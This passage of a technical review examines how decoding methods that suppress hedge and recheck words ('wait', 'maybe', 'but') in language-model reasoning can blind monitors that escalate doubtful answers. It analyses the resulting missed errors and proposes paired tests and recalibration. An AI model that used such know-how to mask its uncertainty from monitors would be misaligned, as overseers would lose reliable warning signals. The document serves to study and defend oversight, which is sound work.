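| None | 6 | 5 | 1 | Goes to the second stage |
| Ban on every hedge | 0 | 5 | 0 | Automatic acceptance |
| Ban on all verification phrases and four of the hedges | 2 | 0 | 2 | Goes to the second stage with twice the score |

When decoding bans every hedge, the monitor accepts the answer even if the reasoning is no more reliable than before. In the last row, the score doubles although the trace contains less expressed doubt, so the monitor may raise a false alarm about a correct answer.

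Existing bans could raise or lower the score. NoWait's list includes "check", "double-check" and "verify" but only one common hedge, "maybe", so it would often raise the score. The nine words that Kim and colleagues banned include four hedges ("perhaps", "maybe", "seems" and "might") and one verification word, so that ban would more often lower it.

If a decoder removed every hedge from all 5,455 traces and accuracy stayed at 80.5%, every answer would pass the first stage and the monitor would escalate nothing. The first stage would accept about 1,060 errors instead of 54. Because the two stages together already accept about 400 errors, the total for the whole policy would rise by a factor of about 2.7. If the decoder instead removed all hedges from a random half of the hedged traces, the first stage would accept about 560 errors, and its accuracy would fall from 96.1% to about 84%.

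The real effect would probably be smaller, since models under a ban often express doubt in other words. Repeating the marker search on new traces might find a substitute such as "it's possible that", if it appeared in at least nine of the 90. But if the hedges did disappear, every ratio and the standard deviation would be 0, making the second-stage formula undefined. The policy switches off the first stage when fewer than four of the 90 traces are free of hedges, but it has no similar safeguard for when nearly all of them are.

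Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that a model or prompt that suppresses hedging could distort both the ratio and the zero-hedge rule, and that they haven't tested this.

### Which words carry the warning

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) found a weaker link between hedges and errors. They collected full traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two sets of questions. The models solved about 70% of the 4,428 mathematics problems in Omni-MATH and correctly answered about 9% of 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects.

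On Omni-MATH, the share of sentences in a trace that contained a hedge had a correlation with correctness of −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On the harder test, the correlations were −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and Claude's was not statistically significant. Even a correlation of −0.24 means that hedging accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness.

The reason this link is weaker than SELFDOUBT's may be partly that the hedge list includes "should", "usually" and "mainly", which often express no doubt. The measure also gives a change from 0% to 5% hedged sentences the same weight as a change from 20% to 25%, whereas Pandey and colleagues got their best results by singling out traces with no hedges.

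Some individual words were more informative. "Guess", "stuck" and "hard" were among the words most consistently associated with wrong answers, and none of them are on the NoWait or CGRS lists. A monitor that used these words could keep working under those bans, unless the ban also stopped the model from reaching the point where it would write "I'm stuck". However, some words may indicate the subject of the question more than the quality of the reasoning. "Equation" and "formula" were associated with right answers, partly because the models did better on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

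Monitors can also use the short explanations that models give for their decisions. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label what teachers said in mathematics lessons, for example as restating a student's answer. The models also briefly justified each label. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the 30,300 justifications to predict whether the label was correct, and it was 81.1% accurate on the rest. Because they split the data at random, justifications for the same remark may have ended up in both parts, which would inflate the accuracy.

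Words such as "might" and "could" were more common in the justifications of wrong labels. The frequency of contrast words such as "but" and "however" did not differ significantly, at 1.63 per 100 words for correct labels and 1.74 for wrong ones. Suppressing "but" would therefore have little effect on this monitor, though suppressing "might" would probably weaken it more. The monitor also used the vocabulary of the task, such as "verbatim" for a correct "restating" label, which a ban on doubt would not remove. Ahtisham and colleagues propose escalating the labels it flags to a person.

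### What "wait" is worth as an alarm

A monitor that treats "wait" as an alarm has to account for how often the word appears when nothing is wrong. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into partial solutions and measured how often the OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" after flawed solutions (the hit rate) and after correct ones (the false-alarm rate). Both rates rose with reinforcement learning.

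Signal detection theory turns the two rates into separate measures. It assumes that the evidence for an error follows a bell curve, with a higher average for flawed solutions than for correct ones, and that the alarm sounds when the evidence passes a threshold. The function z converts a rate into a position on the curve in standard deviations, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
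- criterion: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, so a higher value means the alarm better separates flawed solutions from correct ones. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages. It is positive when the alarm seldom sounds and negative when it sounds readily. For the trained model, z is 0.63 for the hit rate of 73.7% and −0.66 for the false-alarm rate of 25.4%, so the sensitivity is 1.29 and the criterion is about 0.01.

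The table adds a hypothetical monitor for a set of solutions, 10% of which contain an error. The last column assumes that a ban removes "wait" and changes nothing else.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After | After, with "wait" banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% | 0% |
| Sensitivity | 0.77 | 1.29 | None |
| Criterion | 0.46 | 0.01 | None |
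| Chance of an error if "wait" appears | 21% | 24% | It never appears |
| Chance of an error if it doesn't | 7% | 4% | 10% |

Training made "wait" a better signal of errors, but it also made the word appear more often after correct steps. The strength of "wait" as evidence therefore changes during training, and a monitor tuned on one checkpoint may misclassify output from the next. The change also depends on the training method. In versions of OLMo-3 that had first been trained on worked examples, reinforcement learning changed the sensitivity of revision words as a group only from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7B model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32B model.

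Banning "wait" removes a warning sign of errors and makes the word's absence misleading. A monitor tuned on the trained model's ordinary output would estimate a 4% chance of an error whenever "wait" is missing. Under the ban the word is always missing, so the monitor would give every solution a 4% chance of an error, although 10% contain one.

These rates come from small, artificial arithmetic errors. Models may detect their own mistakes less often, because whatever caused a mistake may also make it harder to detect.

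A monitor could instead use another language model to look for revisions in any wording, but that model can also make mistakes. Kou and colleagues compared two such judges with experts' labels for 60 sentences from the base model and the trained one. Based on the experts' labels, the estimated rate of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% with training. Based on one judge's labels, it rose from 1.5% to 12.9%. Based on the other's, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because that judge marked far too many revisions in the base model's text.

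### Entropy under altered decoding

An entropy monitor can detect doubt without any particular word in the output, but its readings can depend on when it measures. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.50 each at one position, and at another gives one token 0.80 and ten others 0.02 each.

| Position | Entropy at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 0.50 | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
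| One token at 0.80, ten at 0.02 | 0.96 nats | 0.05 nats |

Before sharpening, the second position looks more uncertain than the first. Sharpening makes the second look almost certain and leaves the first unchanged. Lowering the alarm threshold can't fix this, because the first position now looks more uncertain than the second.

A word ban can also distort the entropy reading upward. If a model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. Banning "Wait" leaves three equally likely tokens and raises the entropy to 1.10 nats.

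In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) measured how decoding methods affect uncertainty scores. They compared nine methods that involve no random sampling, using chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on trivia questions, summaries, translation and programming. They used the prediction–rejection ratio to measure how well the scores identified poor outputs. This ratio compares the quality of the remaining outputs after discarding the most uncertain first with their quality after discarding the worst first. A perfect ordering scores 100, and a misleading one can score below zero.

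One of the methods, DoLa, favours tokens that gain probability between the model's earlier and later layers, with the aim of making answers more factual. It roughly halved the entropy on trivia questions:

| Model | Average entropy on trivia, greedy | With DoLa | Prediction–rejection ratio, all tasks, greedy | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.13 | 0.05 | 17.9 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.41 | 22.4 | 18.0 |
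| Zephyr 7B | 0.44 | 0.26 | 26.8 | 25.4 |

DoLa distorted the scale of the entropy values more than the ordering of the outputs. With Llama 3, a monitor set to escalate trivia answers with an average entropy above 0.6 nats would flag a typical answer under greedy decoding but not under DoLa. Lowering the threshold would fix that, but not the somewhat worse ordering. Contrastive search, which discourages repetition and largely keeps the original probabilities, instead gave slightly better scores than greedy decoding for all three models.

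Hashimoto and colleagues did not test lower temperatures, word bans or reasoning models, so their results support the mechanism but do not show how large its effect is for the methods discussed here.

Recording the raw logits before the decoder changes them avoids part of the problem. For a given text, the model computes the same logits whatever the decoder does next, so the two positions in the first example would keep their original entropies of 0.69 and 0.96 nats. With an open-weight model, an operator can also recompute the logits later by running the finished text through the model. The raw logits would also show the probability of 0.97 for the banned "Wait". The raw entropy alone would not reveal this, because it is low whenever the model is nearly certain of the next token, even if that token begins a recheck.

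But if a ban prevents a recheck and the model builds confidently on a mistake, the later raw logits reflect that confidence. Averaging entropy over the trace also hides the moment of doubt, since one position with an entropy of 1 nat adds only about 0.001 nats to the average of a 1,000-token trace.

Even undistorted entropy isn't always a good guide to correctness. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) estimated the entropy of the final answer by sampling completions from successive points in a trace. They argue that this entropy tracks correctness if steps that lower it also raise the log-probability of the right answer on average. An individual step can still lower both. If four answers start equally likely and one step raises a wrong answer to 90%, leaving the others equal, the entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.43 nats while the right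 answer falls from 25% to about 3%.

They tested 16 open-weight models by correlating the answer entropy with the surprisal of the correct answer along each trace. A positive correlation means the correct answer tends to become more likely as uncertainty falls. On GSM8K, the correlation was −0.30 for the base Gemma-2-9B and 0.64 for the instruction-tuned version. On harder algebra problems from MATH, it was 0.73 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B but −0.77 for a distilled 7B DeepSeek model.

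Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the poor results on MATH to problems that exceed the models' abilities. That explanation hardly fits the DeepSeek model, since Jiang and colleagues measured over 90% accuracy on MATH-500 for a model of this kind. The experiment's settings, such as a limit on trace length, may be responsible. Whatever the cause, an operator can't assume that an entropy monitor that works for one model and task will work for another. The paper leaves open whether deliberately changing entropy changes the outcome of the reasoning.

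### Signals that don't depend on words of doubt

Defenders of suppression can reply that monitors have other signals. The first three AUROCs below are averages from the SELFDOUBT experiments, in which the hedge-to-verify ratio averaged 0.75 and the full score averaged 0.79. The last comes from a different experiment, so it isn't directly comparable.

| Signal | AUROC | Effect of sharpening | Effect of a word ban |
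|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.70 | Can shorten a trace or cause loops | Shortens traces with many rechecks most |
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.74 | Makes the samples agree more | Indirect, through lost corrections |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | Favours the most likely level | May make it too high |
| Internal vectors after the first step | 0.79 | Small, this early in the trace | Small, this early in the trace |

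Trace length is the easiest signal to measure, but it doesn't always predict accuracy. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that accuracy on Omni-MATH fell by 6.2% for every extra 1,000 words in DeepSeek-R1's traces and by 3% in Claude's. On Humanity's Last Exam, length was unrelated to accuracy.

Word bans are meant to shorten traces, which can undermine a monitor that relies on trace length. Suppose a typical correct trace has 3,000 tokens, 300 of them in rechecks, and a typical wrong one has 9,000, including 5,400 in rechecks. If a ban removed all the rechecks, the traces would shrink to 2,700 and 3,600 tokens. A monitor that escalates any trace over 5,000 tokens would then miss the wrong answer.

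Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers disagree. Sharpening directly reduces this disagreement, while a word ban leaves it largely unchanged unless the ban affects which attempts get corrected. If a single token decides the answer and the model gives the two options probabilities of 60% and 40%, the chance that five samples all agree is 9% at a temperature of 1, 16% at 0.5 and 41% at 0.25. Under greedy decoding they always agree, even if the answer is wrong. An operator could draw the extra samples with ordinary decoding, but for long traces this might use more compute than the suppression saves.

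A model's internal vectors can contain signs of error that never appear in its text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these vectors to predict whether a reasoning trace ends in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B on 200 mathematics problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five samples and 0.68 for the log-probability of the output.

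In a separate comparison using only the first reasoning step, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79 and a text classifier had 0.59. Hedges appeared in at most about 1% of the traces, so banning them would have removed almost nothing. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, also found that linear classifiers could predict eventual correctness after only a few reasoning tokens.

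The 0.95 partly reflects how hard the problems were. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, the average probe scores for Qwen2.5-3B differed by only 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, that is an AUROC of about 0.65. This fits their finding that the probe was poor at choosing among several attempts at one problem. Picking the best-scoring of 12 attempts by the 3B model gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote. For a distilled DeepSeek model, wrong traces didn't score significantly higher than right ones on the same problem, though the test had only 14 suitable problems.

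The probe can still help decide which problems to escalate, because hard problems often need a second opinion. But it doesn't show that the model has detected a particular mistake. Results also varied between models, with an AUROC on new problems of 0.72 to 0.85 for the four other models that Yuan and colleagues tested this way.

Decoding doesn't change the model's weights, and at the start of a trace it has changed little of the text. Early internal vectors are therefore the signal least exposed to suppression, while later ones depend on the text already decoded.

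Even an early reading can become less accurate, because suppression may change the outcome that the probe predicts. Kim and colleagues found that up to 5.3% of a reasoning model's responses reached the right answer through a correction with no visible cause. A probe trained on ordinary traces would learn to predict success in such cases, but a ban could turn some of them into failures. Retraining the probe on traces from the altered decoder would help, but it requires access to the model's internal vectors, which customers of commercial services don't have.

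## Decoding that shortens reasoning and keeps the warning

A decoder can save tokens without suppressing every expression of doubt. Some methods limit reflection only at certain points in the reasoning trace and let the model reconsider elsewhere. Others move the warning out of the trace, for example into a confidence score or a rewritten answer. Published tests mostly measure accuracy and length, so we need a different kind of experiment to find out whether the warnings remain.

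### Raising and lowering reflection in cycles

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CyclicReflex*, argue that a model can reflect too little as well as too much. When they applied TIP's constant penalty to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, accuracy rose on hard problems but fell on easy and medium ones. Their own decoder alternately raises and lowers the logits of reflection words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". At token t, it adds

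δ(t) = A |4((t − C/4) mod C)/C − 2| − A

where A is the largest change and C is the length of a cycle in tokens. The adjustment starts at 0, rises to A a quarter of the way through the cycle, falls to −A at three quarters and returns to 0.

With A = 5, the peak multiplies a word's odds by e⁵, or about 148, and the trough divides them by the same factor. A "Wait" with a probability of 1% rises to 60% at the peak, and one with a probability of 97% falls to 18% at the trough. The decoder can therefore insert a doubt that the model was unlikely to write, or remove one it was almost certain to write, depending only on the position in the text.

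The method hardly saves any tokens. The 7B model's average response on MATH-500 fell from 785 words to 778. Its accuracy rose from 86% to 89% on MATH-500 and from 43% to 50% on AIME 2024. These gains are probably inflated, because Fan and colleagues tuned A and C on the same benchmarks they report. When another team later used one fixed setting for every benchmark, the same model gained only 0.3 points on MATH-500 and one problem on AIME 2024. The 14B model lost 1.1 points on MATH-500.

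The best evidence that CyclicReflex preserves self-correction comes from a separate experiment. Fan and colleagues took 50 problems that the 7B model had answered wrongly, gave it 25%, 50% or all of its faulty trace, and had it answer again five times. The model recovered more often with CyclicReflex than with ordinary decoding, and the advantage grew with the length of the faulty trace. TIP did much worse. One trace contained the error that the digits of 97 add up to 8, which the model kept under ordinary decoding but double-checked and corrected with CyclicReflex.

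The cycles, however, are a problem for a monitor that counts "wait", because they make the word common at some positions and rare at others independently of the reasoning. The monitor would have to correct for position or use the raw logits.

### Intervening when "So" and "But" compete

PathCal, a decoder from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026; a different team from the Jiang and colleagues discussed earlier), intervenes based on how the model's probabilities for words that continue the current line of reasoning ("so", "therefore", "thus") compare with those for words that leave it ("but", "however", "no", "alternatively"). "Wait", "hmm" and "maybe" are on neither list, so the decoder never penalizes them directly.

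At each token, the decoder works as follows:

1. It adds up the probabilities of the continuing words to get C, and those of the competing words to get B. "Alternatively" and the lower-case forms of "but" and "no" count 1.5 times.
2. If C + B is below 0.05, it changes nothing.
3. Otherwise it computes how evenly matched the two groups are: g = 4CB/(C + B)², which is 1 when they are equal and close to 0 when one dominates.
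4. It sets the strength of the intervention to α = 6g × min((B − C + 0.05)/0.2, 1), or to 0 if the bracket is negative.
5. It raises the logits of continuing words by 0.5α and lowers those of competing words by α, or by 1.5α for lower-case "but" and "no".

These invented cases use only "So" and a capitalized "But", with other words making up the rest:

| "So" before | "But" before | α | "So" after | "But" after |
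|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0 | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 1.5 | 58% | 6% |
| 20% | 70% | 4.1 | 93% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 97% | 0.2 | 1% | 96% |

PathCal leaves an almost certain "But" alone, which protects the rechecks that are most likely to be necessary. However, it can nearly eliminate a "But" that the model would otherwise write 70% of the time, as the third row shows.

Jiang and colleagues tested four reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy rose or stayed the same in all 20 combinations. With the distilled 7B model, responses to AIME 2024 became 12% shorter while accuracy rose from 33.3% to 43.3%. QwQ-32B's accuracy rose 10 points on the same test, but its responses became slightly longer. An ablation on MATH-500 supports the timing rule. When the decoder intervened all the time, responses shrank from 1,410 tokens to 1,150 and accuracy stayed at 85.6%. With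 the timing rule, responses shrank only to 1,281 tokens, but accuracy was 87.4%.

The size of the gains is uncertain. A ten-point gain on AIME 2024 is three more problems solved, and the main results come from one response per problem with a single random seed. The distilled models also had a limit of 8,192 tokens, so shorter traces could raise the score just by reaching an answer before the limit.

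Another experiment in the same paper casts some doubt on the rule itself. Jiang and colleagues cut off traces at various points, forced the next word to be "So" or "But", and measured how often the 7B model then reached the right answer. They looked separately at points where the model's chance of success was between 25% and 75%:

| Test | Success after "So" | Success after "But" |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 57.5% | 50.3% |
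| AIME 2024 | 58.8% | 52.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 36.8% | 47.1% |

On AIME 2025, "But" was the better choice at these positions, yet PathCal favours "So" when the two compete. The model's AIME 2025 score still rose by 10 points, so either the two words compete at different positions or some of these numbers are noise. Noise is quite likely, because each estimate used only four continuations per forced word.

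PathCal acts only inside the reasoning trace, after the first 100 tokens, so it does not directly change the wording of caveats in the final answer. However, a "But" missing from the trace can still affect which problems the answer warns about.

### Limiting rechecks after repeated answers

*CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a decoder that suppresses certain words only after the model appears to have settled on an answer. After each reasoning step, the model writes a trial answer on a side branch, much as in CGRS. Once several trial answers in a row are identical, the decoder suppresses "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" but lets the reasoning continue. It never suppresses "But", "However" or "Maybe".

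The hard version bans the three words from that point. The soft version applies a penalty that grows with use:

penalty = −10(1 − ρᶜ)

Here c is the number of these words the model has written since its trial answers agreed, and ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. The first such word carries no penalty, so the model can always start one more recheck as it normally would, which seems a sensible safeguard against confident errors. With ρ = 0.5, the penalty lowers the second word's logit by 5 and the third's by 7.5.

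In a pilot experiment on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 46.0% of the time when its trial answers first agreed and 56.4% of the time when it carried on reasoning normally. In at least 10.4% of cases, then, the model had repeated a wrong answer and later replaced it with the right one. Some of these wrong answers may have been tentative early guesses, but a decoder that stops as soon as trial answers agree would have returned them.

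Suppressing "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" after agreement saved 19.9% of the remaining tokens, with accuracy close to that of ordinary decoding. So most of these late corrections evidently didn't depend on those words. This is encouraging for conditional suppression in general, though some corrections could still have been lost without much change in overall accuracy.

Across five benchmarks, the soft version shortened the 7B model's responses by 21% and raised average accuracy from 64.6% to 66.5%. The hard version shortened them by 25% and raised accuracy to 65.7%. A competing method that stops as soon as consecutive trial answers match cut tokens by 83%, but its accuracy was only 36.1%. Generating the trial answers also takes computation, which offsets part of CALM's reduction.

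The trial answers could also serve as a warning. An operator could escalate a response whose trial answers never agreed, or agreed only after many changes. This would replace some of the information lost when decoding suppresses "wait", but it would miss wrong answers that the model repeated from the start.

### Training a model to signal uncertainty

Words like "wait" and "maybe" matter less if the model warns of uncertainty in another way. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models in two ways. One model gave a confidence score after its answer, and the other wrote a special marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact.

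For the confidence score, the reward in reinforcement learning was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest at p = q. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by stating 60%, but only 0.24 by stating 95%. Honest confidence therefore earns the most, whatever the accuracy.

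On factual questions, this training lowered the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. But the confidence score was still unreliable in places. In a test of 500 questions, the model gave 182 answers a confidence of around 60%, and 37.6% of those were correct. An operator who accepted every answer above 50% would let through many of these errors.

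The marker used a different set of rewards:

| | Marker | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.5 | 5 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −2 |

The reward also penalized using the marker more than twice. If e is the chance of error, the expected reward is 3.5(1 − e) with the marker and 5(1 − e) − 2e without it, so the marker increases the expected reward when e exceeds 1.5/3.5, or 43%. That threshold is too high for uses where a 10% chance of error should trigger escalation. Lowering it to 10% would require a penalty of 13.5 instead of 2 for an unmarked error.

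After training, the marker appeared in 68.9% of responses. By the paper's averages, it appeared with about 82% of the wrong answers and 36% of the right ones. About 41% of the answers without a marker were still wrong, so the absence of a marker does not make an answer reliable. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of the gain may come from formatting, because the untrained model gave an explicit final answer in only 58.9% of its responses.

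The signals were useful for deciding when to search. With the confidence score as the trigger, the model searched on 48.1% of questions and answered 41.6% exactly right. With the marker, it searched on 61.4% and answered 40.9% exactly right. A baseline that always searched answered 28.4% exactly right. Part of the gap may reflect better answers from the trained models, but asking an untrained model for the same signals did much worse, at 20.5% to 21.8%.

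Guo and colleagues did not combine these signals with a decoder that shortens reasoning. Sharpening can remove a special marker just as it can remove a hedge, and a shorter trace may make a confidence score less reliable. An operator would have to exempt the signal from any logit intervention and check that it still works on the shortened traces.

### Rewriting the answer to match measured confidence

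The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* needs no retraining of the model that answers. It puts hedges back after the answer is complete, in these steps:

1. The model answers each question 20 times. A program groups the answers by meaning and takes one from the largest group.
2. The share of answers in that group gives a first estimate of confidence, μ.
3. A correction turns μ into μ′ = σ(w log(μ/(1 − μ)) + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The values of w and b come from questions with known answers.
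4. The program looks up five hedging expressions that readers would associate with roughly that confidence.
5. Another language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

Suppose 18 of 20 answers agree, so μ is 0.90. If the model's past answers were overconfident and gave w = 0.8 and b = −0.9, the corrected confidence would be 0.70. "The dam opened in 1936" might then become "The dam probably opened in 1936". This restores a caveat the decoder suppressed, provided the samples still disagree enough to reveal the doubt.

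Three tests, run on five open-weight models, covered academic multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension and questions that invite common misconceptions. When confidence was measured by agreement among samples, rewriting lowered the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on the three tests. With a correction fitted on a different test, the reduction was still 30% to 62%. Rewriting also worked much better than just prompting the model to hedge.

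These figures are partly circular because the same three language models scored both how confident each hedging expression sounds and the rewritten answers. The researchers checked these models against human ratings, but a test with real readers would be more convincing.

The more serious obstacle is computation. If a decoder shortens each trace by 25% and the system then samples 20 of them, it uses as much computation as 15 ordinary traces. Two other sources of confidence, which can require less computation, also reduced the error. One is token probabilities, though in these tests they still came from the 20 samples. The other is the wording of the original answer, which is a poor choice here because the decoder may have changed it. And if every sample repeats the same mistake, the method will rewrite a wrong answer in confident language.

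### A paired test for lost warnings

To find out whether a decoder removes useful warnings, researchers can run the same questions with and without it:

1. Choose questions with known answers, enough to produce a few hundred wrong ones.
2. Run the model with both decoders, using the same prompts and token limit. Then run the ordinary decoder again, to see how many answers change by chance.
3. Count hedges and caveats separately for right and wrong answers. Use a judge that recognizes paraphrases as well as a word list.
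4. Compute the calibration error and AUROC of each confidence signal.
5. Escalate the same share of answers from each run, starting with the most doubtful, and count the errors among the rest.

Separate counts matter because fewer hedges can be an improvement. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found, in 15,282 traces from 15 models, that training models to reason makes them admit uncertainty more often. Removing uninformative admissions from right answers would do no harm.

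The fifth step is needed because averages can hide failures at the threshold a system uses to make decisions. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improves overall accuracy in detecting unsafe or invented content, but can make a detector miss more cases when it must keep false alarms very low.

In this invented example, a monitor uses hedges in the answers to 1,000 questions:

| | Ordinary decoder | Suppressing decoder |
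|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 800 |
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 91% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 120 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 80 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| AUROC of hedging | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Errors accepted if every hedged answer is escalated | 80 | 170 |
| Errors accepted if 200 answers are escalated | 80 | About 143 |

Accuracy is 80% with both decoders, but the number of accepted errors more than doubles under the monitor's existing rule, partly because it escalates only 50 answers instead of 200. If the operator escalates another 150 unhedged answers at random, the monitor catches about 27 more errors but still accepts 143. The last row therefore measures information that a new threshold can't recover.

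In both columns, 60% of the hedged answers are wrong, so looking only at those answers would miss the problem. The average confidence reveals part of it, because the model's overconfidence rises from 2 points to 11.

Pairing the runs also shows how individual answers changed. The decoder may have fixed 40 answers and spoiled 40 others, leaving the total at 800 right answers. The most worrying cases are questions the model used to get right or hedge on and now gets wrong without a hedge. Comparing their number with the number of such changes between the two ordinary runs shows how many are due to chance.

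The usual mathematics benchmarks are too small to measure reliably how often a model hedges its wrong answers. A model that solves 24 of 30 AIME problems gives only six wrong answers. If it hedges 60% of its wrong answers, the standard error of that rate is 20 percentage points with six wrong answers and about 3.5 points with 200.

### Recalibrating after a change

A separate warning signal adds few tokens if the model states a percentage, but that percentage has to stay accurate. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that calibration was worst at moderate reasoning lengths, where the model had committed to an answer but had not reasoned long enough to correct a mistake. A decoder that cuts long traces to a moderate length could therefore make a previously reliable confidence score overconfident.

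*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) supports the same conclusion for tasks with several correct solutions. As the tasks got harder, models with short reasoning found fewer of the solutions but stayed highly confident, while models with long reasoning became less confident. Changing the temperature had little effect on the calibration error. At least for these tasks, shortening the reasoning seems a stronger reason to recalibrate than changing the temperature.

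A new model also needs new checks, because the word lists and any correction fitted to the old model's confidence may no longer apply. Repeating the paired test requires new questions with known answers, which are expensive in fields where only experts can judge the answers.

Between full tests, an operator could send a random 5% of requests through the ordinary decoder. If the altered decoder saves 20% of the tokens, the overall saving falls to 19%. The operator could compare hedge and escalation rates between the two groups without an answer key, and so spot a sudden gap early. Someone would still have to check a sample of the accepted answers to see whether more are wrong.
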